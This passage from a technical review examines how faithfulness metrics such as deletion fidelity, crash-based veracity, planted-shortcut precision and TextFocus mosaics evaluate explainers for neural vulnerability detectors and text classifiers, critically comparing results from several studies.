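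Another measurement suggests that the deletion test did detect the change in TokenLSTM. When the researchers masked all the fixing lines, the probability fell by 0.527 before retraining and by 0.59 afterwards. Altering LRP's top seven tokens lowered it more than masking those lines did before retraining (by 0.76), but less afterwards (by 0.50). One would expect this if the original detector relied heavily on other code, LRP found some of that code, and retraining then shifted the detector towards the fixing lines. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two edits may remove different numbers of tokens.

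Results for the graph-based detectors were mixed. For Reveal, the fidelity of GradCAM, a gradient-based explainer, fell from 0.45 to 0.21 at k = 7, while its coverage of fixing lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68. For IVDetect, GradCAM's fidelity and coverage both rose slightly, and DeepLift's both fell. Masking Reveal's fixing lines had slightly less effect after retraining (0.154, down from 0.179), although three of its explainers covered more of those lines. Cheng and colleagues take this as another sign that masking cannot reliably measure reliance. It could also mean that Reveal had become less sensitive to missing code in general.

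### Code repaired by hand

If a detector's predictions depend on the flaw itself, it should label any correct repair as safe. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged samples for each of the six types of flaw and repaired them by hand in new ways, using only tokens that already occurred in SARD. In the example, one hand repair shrinks `dest` to 50 characters, and another makes `memmove` copy only 50 characters. The seven detectors correctly labelled 74% to 98% of the standard repairs as safe, but only 10% to 32% of the hand repairs. DeepWuKong had the largest fall, from 97% to 10%.

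At least one of the hand repairs appears faulty. In the published code for the version that shrinks `dest`, the last assignment still writes to position 99, which now lies outside the buffer, so a detector would be right to flag it. If other hand repairs have similar faults, the detectors did better than these figures suggest, though such faults would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

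The hand repairs also show why good coverage of the fixing lines is weak evidence of understanding. Both leave the 50-character allocation unchanged. A detector that treats `new char[50]` as dangerous would flag the original function, accept the standard repair and wrongly flag a correct hand repair. A faithful explanation of this detector would highlight the allocation and score high on coverage, even though the detector never compares the sizes of the two buffers.

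DeepWuKong provides clearer evidence that detectors can rely on irrelevant features. A preprocessing fault had given the same variables different placeholder names in the vulnerable and repaired versions of one program. DeepWuKong labelled both versions correctly, but got both wrong when Cheng and colleagues changed the order of the placeholders, so it was relying on the names, at least for this program.

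### Explainer, detector or metric?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for assessing explainers of vulnerability detectors. The low coverage supports this conclusion only if a good explanation has to point to the flaw. The table shows the results that an ideal deletion test, whose edits have no side effects, would give in four simple cases.

| The detector relies on | The explainer highlights | Fidelity | Line coverage |
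|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed lines | The flawed lines | High | High |
| The flawed lines | Other code | Low | Low |
| An artifact elsewhere | That artifact | High | Low |
| An artifact elsewhere | The flawed lines | Low | High |

High fidelity with low coverage, the usual result on SARD, matches the third case, in which the explainer works correctly and the detector is at fault. If a detector relies on artifacts, a faithful explanation should highlight those artifacts and miss the flaw. A metric that penalised this would favour explanations that hide the detector's reliance on artifacts. In this respect, the evidence that detectors learn artifacts supports the fidelity score.

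Real deletion tests do have side effects, however. If an irrelevant edit flips the label only because the edited code is unusual for the detector's input, fidelity can be high for an explanation that identified neither the flaw nor the basis for the detector's prediction. The experiment with random edits cannot rule this out because it does not compare deletions with harmless changes such as consistent renaming. The metric may therefore be partly at fault, but low coverage does not establish this.

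Explanations may also miss the labelled lines because the labels are wrong. One SARD function copies 100 characters into a buffer it receives from another function. The function does not specify the buffer's size, so its code alone does not show whether the copy overflows, and SARD includes the same code as both vulnerable and safe. The researchers labelled all such cases vulnerable. They also warn of errors in the Fan dataset and cite a study that found mislabelling rates of 20% to 71% in real-world vulnerability datasets.

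Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test whether the explanations describe the detectors accurately. They relied on the comparison between original and retrained detectors, and infer from it that explainers other than "perturbation-based" ones can capture part of what a detector does. This distinction is unclear because LIME and SHAP, which they classify as surrogate methods, also compute their scores from altered copies of the input. SHAP also had the largest increase in fixing-line coverage after TokenLSTM was retrained. The researchers add that token-level explanations fit line-level labels poorly and that how best to calculate coverage is still an open question.

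Their objection to perturbation-based explainers also applies to the work of Deqing Zou and colleagues, who in 2021 published a heuristic search for the most important tokens in the slices that VulDeePecker and SySeVR use. If a detector relies on artifacts, the search should return those artifacts, or tokens whose removal happens to change its prediction, so it is a poor way to locate a flaw. The detector's developer may still want those tokens, because they show what to remove from the training data.

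Deletion fidelity cannot establish that an explanation points to the vulnerability, so a developer who wants to repair code should not choose an explainer by that score alone. The results do not show, however, that fidelity fails to measure what the detector relied on.

### Checking highlights against crashes

Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, evaluate location without relying on labelled lines. They distinguish criteria that concern only the explanation and the model, such as the drop after removing top-ranked features, from "veracity", meaning how well the highlighted lines correspond to a real vulnerability. To measure veracity, they use a directed fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs and steers them towards chosen lines. The procedure has four steps:

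1. The detector classifies a piece of code, and the explainer scores its lines.
2. The researchers select the k highest-scoring lines.
3. The fuzzer tries to reach those lines and make the program crash.
4. The researchers reproduce each crash and compare the lines that ran with the highlighted ones.

The main example is CVE-2016-1834, a flaw in the XML library libxml2. A very long string overflows the variable that counts its characters, making the length negative. The program then reserves too little memory, and a later `memcpy` call writes past the end of that memory. The fix checks for a negative length directly after the line that stores it.

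Three explanations of Reveal's prediction highlight different lines of this code. GradCAM highlights the line that stores the length, just before the place where the repair goes. SmoothGrad highlights the line that increases the counter and a harmless return statement. GNNExplainer highlights the line directly after the crash. Ganz and colleagues argue that their method would rank GNNExplainer first here because its line is closest to the crash, although GNNExplainer had the worst results on the criteria of an earlier study. Measuring distance from the repair would favour GradCAM instead. Triggering and fixing lines present the same difficulty, since a flaw can have more than one reasonable location.

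In the experiments, criteria such as descriptive accuracy gave inconsistent results, while explainers designed for graphs did best when judged by crashes. This contradicted earlier advice on choosing explainers for vulnerability detection. A reproduced crash proves that something is wrong with the code. However, the method cannot assess highlighted code that the program can never reach, and a fuzzer may miss a real flaw.

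However, crashes don't show what the detector based its prediction on. An explainer that ignored the detector and highlighted every `memcpy` call would score well on veracity for programs that crash at those calls. Veracity therefore complements deletion fidelity but cannot replace it.

### Transformer-based detectors

Cheng and colleagues' sequence-based detectors are all recurrent networks. Newer detectors often use transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers, that were already trained on large amounts of code. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, tested three of these: CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5. They trained each on three datasets and tested it on BigVul, which Cheng and colleagues call the Fan dataset.

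Their measure, Detection Alignment, uses the scores of all lines instead of a top-k set. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1. Each flawed line has a target value of 1, and every other line has a target of 0:

`alignment = Σ min(score, target) / Σ max(score, target)`, summed over all lines

An explanation that scores every flawed line 1 and every other line 0 has an alignment of 1. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0. The table gives the averages for explanations from integrated gradients and from first-layer attention weights.

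| Training data | Model | F1 | Alignment, integrated gradients | Alignment, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078 | 0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.112 | 0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

Models with an F1 above 0.9 did not have better alignment. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a flaw cause most of the correct detections. Models trained on PrimeVul, the third dataset, either had an alignment close to zero or failed to learn the task.

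These low values are weaker evidence than they seem, because small scores on many harmless lines reduce alignment sharply. In one of the paper's examples, a function copies a name with `strcpy` without checking its length. The `strcpy` line scores 0.35, and the other lines total 7.39, so alignment is 0.35 / 8.39, or 0.042. If `strcpy` had the highest possible score and nothing else changed, alignment would be 1 / 8.39, or 0.119. This is about the average in the table, so flawed lines could often rank first even when average alignment is near 0.1. The results do not include a random baseline, which would help to interpret the figures.

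The models' limited input length also lowers the score. Of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test, 426 were too long for the models, which processed only the first 510 tokens. An explainer cannot give any weight to a flawed line beyond that point.

For the `strcpy` function, a CodeBERT model trained on Devign gave a high score to a harmless `memcpy` line. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, since it occurs 766 times among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable training functions, while `strcpy` appears in only 36. This is plausible, but `memcpy` may be more common in all code, so they would also need the counts for safe functions to show that it predicts the label. The scores in this example also come from attention weights, which the researchers describe as often unreliable. They accept that a poor explainer could cause some of the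 misalignment.

Pintore and colleagues do not measure deletion fidelity, so their results cannot show whether the highlighted lines affected the predictions. *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (Roy, Roy and Roy, 2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare seven explainers on four transformer models of code. One of the seven is their own CoScoreX, which scores tokens using similar code and examples from the opposite class. Roy and colleagues report that its fidelity was competitive and stable across models and tasks, and that it was particularly good at finding small sets of tokens that preserve a prediction. Such a set could consist entirely of artifacts. They list the scope of masking-based metrics and the similarity of their datasets among the study's limitations.

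Neither study reports both the fidelity of a transformer's explanations and how well those same explanations locate the flaw, so it is uncertain whether the mismatch is as large as it was for the recurrent detectors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test detectors based on language models, but they expect part of the problem to persist because such detectors still learn only to separate vulnerable code from safe code. That expectation is reasonable because CodeBERT and LineVul learn from the same kinds of dataset, with one label per function, and this training does not penalise shortcuts that predict the label.

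The transformers' results across datasets fit this view. LineVul's F1 on BigVul was 0.91 when trained on BigVul but 0.11 when trained on Devign, which suggests that what it learned from Devign was of little use on BigVul. However, bad labels may explain much of the gap, because earlier research found that only 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels were accurate.

The fidelity figures should not be carried over to other models. Transformers split names into different tokens and have usually seen masks during their general training, so they may respond differently when tokens are deleted. Generative models that receive only a prompt differ even more, because they may not have been trained on these vulnerability datasets. Researchers could check models like LineVul by running a deletion test on the explanations that Pintore and colleagues collected, with random scores as a baseline for both fidelity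 and alignment.

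## Checking the score where the right answer is known

To check explainers, or the deletion score itself, researchers need cases in which they know what the model relied on. A crash or a patch is not enough, because it shows where a program is faulty but not what a detector relied on. Several teams have built suitable cases by inserting a token that determines the label, joining sentences whose classes they know, or training on labels that no token can predict.

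In each construction, the right answer is known because the model is unlike ordinary ones. The artificial classifier depends entirely on one token, while an ordinary sentiment classifier combines many weaker clues. An explainer may find the single token and still miss those clues, so success on an artificial case is weaker evidence that the explainer works than failure is that it doesn't.

### Planting a shortcut

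*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* plants a rule in the training data. In its simplest version, the new token `#0` or `#1` decides the label. The test has four main steps:

1. The researchers copy random texts from a real dataset, insert `#0` or `#1` at a random position, and set the label to match the token, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
2. They train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
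3. They test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
4. They run each explainer on the first model and record where it ranks the planted token.

The third step checks the answer key. Models trained with the shortcut labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, which shows that they learned it. Models trained without the shortcut were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label.

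Two harder rules use a pair of tokens. In one, `#0` or `#1` determines the label only if a third token also appears. In the other, `#0` and `#1` both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The researchers also scattered single tokens from these pairs through ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not rely on just one token.

Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of shortcut tokens. The rank is how far down the list a user must read to find all of them. If the shortcut tokens are `#0` and `#1` and an explainer ranks them first and tenth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 10. The table gives precision on short film reviews (SST-2) for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

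| Explainer | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, root of summed squares | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
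| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random scores never exceeded 0.10. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the many numbers for each token into one score. For BERT, the first method reached at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, while averaging never exceeded 0.46. The results come from a single training run per model, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

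An explainer's result on one network can't be assumed to hold on another. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. An explainer's settings also affect its result. For BERT and the single-token rule, integrated gradients ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 depending on the baseline and on whether it explained the logit or the probability.

A method can also score well on precision while ranking one of the tokens very low. On long film reviews with the token-in-context rule, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, not far below the 0.87 of the best gradient method. But LIME often ranked one token at the top and the other much lower, so a user would have to read down to rank 97 on average to find both, compared with rank 2 for the gradient method.

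### What a deletion test would report

The paper does not calculate deletion scores for these explanations, although it notes that earlier tests based on changes in probability led to conflicting advice. We can still make some predictions from the design.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 because a review contains `#1`. With that token deleted, the model must rely on the prose. The probability may fall only to 0.95 if the prose is positive, a drop of 0.04, but to 0.05 if it is negative, a drop of 0.94. The planted labels don't depend on the prose, so both cases are about equally common, and a perfect explanation would have an average deletion fidelity of about 0.49. It would still beat an explanation that selected irrelevant words, but the score would understate how fully the model relied on the token. The researchers also built test texts in which the shortcut always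 contradicts the original label. Precision hardly changed on these texts, but deletion fidelity should almost double.

For the two-token rules, deletion would probably fail to separate good explainers from mediocre ones. As with "not" and "bad", a top-2 set with only one of the two tokens should score about as high as the correct pair. For the LSTM on the ordered pair, precision is 0.51 for the gradient method in the first row and 0.92 for gradient times input. If the first method nearly always finds exactly one of the two tokens, deletion fidelity at k = 2 could be almost the same for both methods. This comparison would take little extra work, because the models and the answer key already exist.

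### Shortcuts with a partial effect

Planted tokens that decide every label are an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The model learned mostly from the prose, but the names still influenced it. When the researchers put the name from the negative reviews into positive ones, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3%.

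They then compared the score an explainer gave this name with the score it gave a random name in the same position. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, as did the researchers' own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads back to the tokens.

The right answer is known here only on average. A 30-point fall in accuracy means that the name changed the decision in at least 30% of the positive reviews, but it may have had little effect on many of the others. A low score for the name in one review could therefore be correct. This experiment resembles ordinary shortcut learning more closely than `#1` does, but the right answer for any single text is unknown.

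### Text mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) controls the input and leaves the model unchanged. It joins two or four sentences into a "mosaic", with half from the class to be explained and half from other classes. It uses only sentences that the model classifies correctly when given each one alone. A faithful explainer should give positive scores to words in the target-class sentences and negative scores to words in the others.

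Their measure adds up the positive and negative scores in each sentence, divides by the sentence's length, and calculates the share that lies in the right place:

`TextFocus = (positive in target + negative in others) / all scores, ignoring sign`

Suppose the positive scores in a target sentence add up to 0.6 and the negative ones to −0.1, while those in the other sentence add up to 0.1 and −0.2. Ignoring the signs, TextFocus is (0.6 + 0.2) / 1.0, or 0.8. The formula printed in the paper keeps the signs and would give 1.0 here, which cannot be what the researchers intended.

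The test covered six explainers on DistilBERT classifiers for two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and the longer IMDB reviews, and one collection of tweets labelled with emotions. Integrated gradients scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDB and 0.943 on the tweets. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 on the same three datasets, in that order. The other four explainers (plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepLift and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based sampling method) scored close to 0.5, the level expected from chance.

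Mariotti and colleagues replaced the trained SST-2 model with one with random parameters. The average score for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high score depends on what the model learned. They also repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic and found that the sentence's position barely affected the ranking of its words.

However, the answer key identifies the right sentence but not the right word, so an explainer could give all its weight to "the" in a positive sentence and score 1. The key is also valid only if a sentence gives the model the same evidence alone as it does next to a sentence of the opposite class, and mosaics are unusual inputs for a classifier trained on single reviews. Finally, a mostly positive review may contain some criticism, and a faithful explainer would lose points for identifying it.

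### Why the answer keys disagree about explainers

LIME does well with planted tokens, actor names and mosaics, and it usually does well in deletion tests. This agreement is informative because the mosaic score involves no deletion, so it cannot favour LIME for removing tokens. The results for gradients and integrated gradients differ much more between tests.

Part of the conflict over gradients comes from how the gradient values are combined. Mariotti and colleagues averaged them, and averaging also did badly in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. The version that found nearly every planted token in BERT gives only positive scores, which suit the planted-token test but not the mosaic test. If a mosaic joins "a wonderful film" and "a dreadful film", this version may correctly give high scores to both "wonderful" and "dreadful" because the model is sensitive to both. About half of the total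 score then falls in the wrong sentence, so TextFocus is about 0.5. In the planted-token test, there is seldom opposing evidence of similar strength, so the missing sign does no harm.

In a deletion test on mixed reviews, however, the missing sign can lower the score, as it did for "slow but wonderful". A method that is excellent for finding an unknown shortcut can therefore score poorly on deletion in ordinary reviews. In Zhou and Shah's deletion test on RoBERTa, plain gradients scored well below LIME and integrated gradients. This is closer to the mosaic result than to the planted-token result.

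The results for integrated gradients are harder to explain. The method did well on mosaics with every baseline that Mariotti and colleagues tried. One of these was MASK, which gave a precision of only 0.48 or 0.71 for the single planted token in BERT, so the choice of baseline alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that precision requires the exact token to rank first, while the mosaic test counts any positive score in the right sentence. Scores that are noisy for individual words could still add up correctly over a sentence. The models also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

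### Random scores as the known wrong answer

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) evaluated the metrics instead of the explainers in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They began with the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", for which one metric ranked LIME first of four explainers and another ranked it last.

They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Because explanations with known faithfulness aren't available, they paired real explanations with random scores for the same text and assumed that the real one was almost always more faithful. For each dataset and model, they drew 8,000 pairs, choosing the explainer at random from LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. They also counted how many times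 each metric must run the classifier.

The table averages the results over two collections of film reviews and one of news items. CNN stands for a convolutional network.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
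| Share of tokens removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether removing the top token flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The monotonicity metric adds tokens in order from least to most important and correlates their scores with the rising probability. The correlation metric compares each token's score with the drop in probability when only that token is missing. Both need one model run per token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need five runs, one for each percentage of tokens, so Chan and colleagues recommend them.

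The 92% failure rate in the last row comes mostly from ties, not from random explanations scoring better than real ones. Removing one token seldom changes the decision, so the two explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

At a diagnosticity of 77%, comprehensiveness failed to score the real explanation higher than the random one in almost a quarter of the BERT pairs. Some of those real explanations may have been no better than random. But if most were better, the score is unreliable for a single text, even when the alternative is random, and researchers should use it only as an average over many texts. The figure also depends on the details of the metric, since Zhao and Aletras obtained a much lower one for their version of comprehensiveness.

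Rating real explainers above random scores is a low standard for a metric. Users want to choose between LIME and integrated gradients, and a metric can rate both above random scores without ranking them correctly. A metric could even pass without running the classifier. If real explainers tend to highlight adjectives in film reviews, a metric that counts adjectives among the top tokens would often rate those explainers above random scores, although it measures nothing about the model. Including occlusion among the real explainers also makes the test somewhat circular, because occlusion, like the metric being tested, computes its scores by deleting tokens.

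The assumption behind the pairs also limits how finely the metrics can be compared. Chan and colleagues prove that if the real explanation is the better one with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. For BERT, comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity 3.4 percentage points higher than monotonicity. That order is guaranteed only if ε is below about 1.7%, which means real explanations must be worse than random ones in fewer than one pair in 59. The planted-token results make this doubtful for some explainers. Averaged gradients missed the single planted token in BERT more than half the time, although they still found it far more often than random scores did.

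*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces the random scores with a more convincing unfaithful explanation. It edits a model's knowledge to create two versions, one whose answer involves Berlin and one whose answer involves London, and collects an explanation from each. The Berlin explanation should be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Both explanations are coherent, so a metric cannot succeed just by detecting noise. The method needs care because in some tasks a single explanation may be faithful to both versions.

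Chan and colleagues suggest linear models as a future source of correct explanations. Edin and colleagues later used such models to show that perfect explanations can have unequal scores. Diagnosticity cannot detect this problem because it compares explanations of one model at a time. Shanklin and colleagues caution more generally that showing a metric is reliable does not establish that it measures the right thing.

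### Labels that nothing can predict

A metric should also give sensible results when there is no evidence to find. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, with labels assigned at random. One of their three datasets contained only punctuation marks in random order. As expected, the models performed at chance level on new sequences.

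The explainers still showed consistent preferences. On the punctuation dataset, plain gradients for BERT favoured certain positions far more than the other five explainers did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the positions of their top tokens were 0.44 away from an even spread, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the others. Since neither position nor punctuation predicted the label, Kamp and colleagues expected a biased explainer to get a worse faithfulness score.

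With one token removed, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six explainers and both models. With only that token kept, sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. These results conflict under the usual reading, in which a comprehensiveness of zero is bad and a sufficiency of zero is very good. Together they suggest that the probability hardly depends on which tokens are present. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the metrics cannot detect this kind of bias in a model that has learned nothing, but could help show that it has learned nothing.

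The second conclusion is more useful than it may sound, and the first is not much of a criticism of deletion. If no token affects the output, a test of reliance has no basis for scoring one top token above another. The gradient's bias toward certain positions is a real defect, but a researcher has to look for it in the explanations themselves.

As Kamp and colleagues describe it, the test tracks the probability of the correct label, but here the correct labels are random. If removing a particular comma always lowered the probability of class 1, the correct label's probability would fall for sequences labelled 1 and rise for those labelled 0, and the changes would cancel out. The same can happen in a test that tracks the probability of "true news" for every article. Tracking the probability of the predicted class would show whether this happened.

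This may also explain an apparent conflict with the finding by Zafar and colleagues that explainers do better than random selection even on untrained classifiers. Their measure depends on changes in the predicted label, which cannot cancel out.

Chan and colleagues' favourable verdict on the score is therefore compatible with Kamp and colleagues' unfavourable one. Chan's team used accurate classifiers and tested whether the score can distinguish an informed ranking from noise, whereas Kamp's team removed all the information a ranking could reflect.

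### Highlighted words in dementia transcripts

In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) show how hard a deletion score is to interpret when the right answer is unknown, as it usually is in real applications. They studied three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of a child reaching for cookies. Two are ordinary classifiers, and one of these also receives a prompt. The third fills in a missing diagnosis word at the end of that prompt and was slightly more accurate than the others (83% against 81%).

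For this third model, integrated gradients gave high scores to words such as "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies". These words come from the picture or everyday conversation and are not obvious signs of dementia. The model may have learned the vocabulary of the task, or integrated gradients may have given high scores to the wrong words.

The researchers masked the words with the highest positive scores and measured how far the probability of dementia fell. In a second test, called insertion, they restored those words to a masked transcript and measured how far the probability rose. Positive values are better in both tests.

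| Model | Deletion, 5% / 20% / 50% of tokens | Insertion, 5% / 20% / 50% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the diagnosis | 0.008 / 0.006 / −0.032 | −0.019 / −0.035 / −0.092 |
| Classifier | 0.026 / 0.014 / 0.007 | 0.037 / 0.081 / 0.122 |
| Classifier with prompt | 0.030 / 0.043 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.079 / 0.123 |

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the most accurate model has the least faithful explanations. The insertion results support this, since restoring words that supposedly indicate dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia. The deletion results are much weaker evidence, because the drops for the two classifiers are at most about as large as the standard deviation across five training runs, and the study has no random baseline.

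The numbers are hard to interpret, partly because the tests track the probability of dementia in all 48 transcripts, half of which come from healthy speakers. Many of those probably start with a low probability, which leaves little room for a drop even if the explanation is perfect. The description of the insertion test is also ambiguous. If the starting transcript lacked only the selected words, restoring them would reverse the deletion and give the same number. The deletion and insertion values differ widely, so the insertion test presumably started from a transcript with more words masked.

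When words were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, masking the top 50% had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the predicted probability of dementia by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that many of these words were evidence against dementia. But a transcript with half its words missing might also resemble disordered speech, and the researchers acknowledge that heavy masking creates out-of-distribution inputs.

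Using a second explainer did not settle which words mattered. Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens, also highlighted picture vocabulary and conversational words, but it gave the same direction as integrated gradients for only 11 of 20 leading tokens. For example, one method scored "cookies" as evidence for dementia and the other scored it as evidence against.

To investigate the weak scores, the researchers could plant a shortcut by adding an artificial token to some training transcripts. They would then confirm that each model had learned to use the token and check whether integrated gradients ranked it first. If it ranked first in the two classifiers but not in the model that fills in the diagnosis, the scores would probably be weak because integrated gradients fails on that kind of model. If it ranked first in all three, it would be more plausible that the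 third model's evidence for dementia is spread over combinations of words that no ranking of single tokens can capture.
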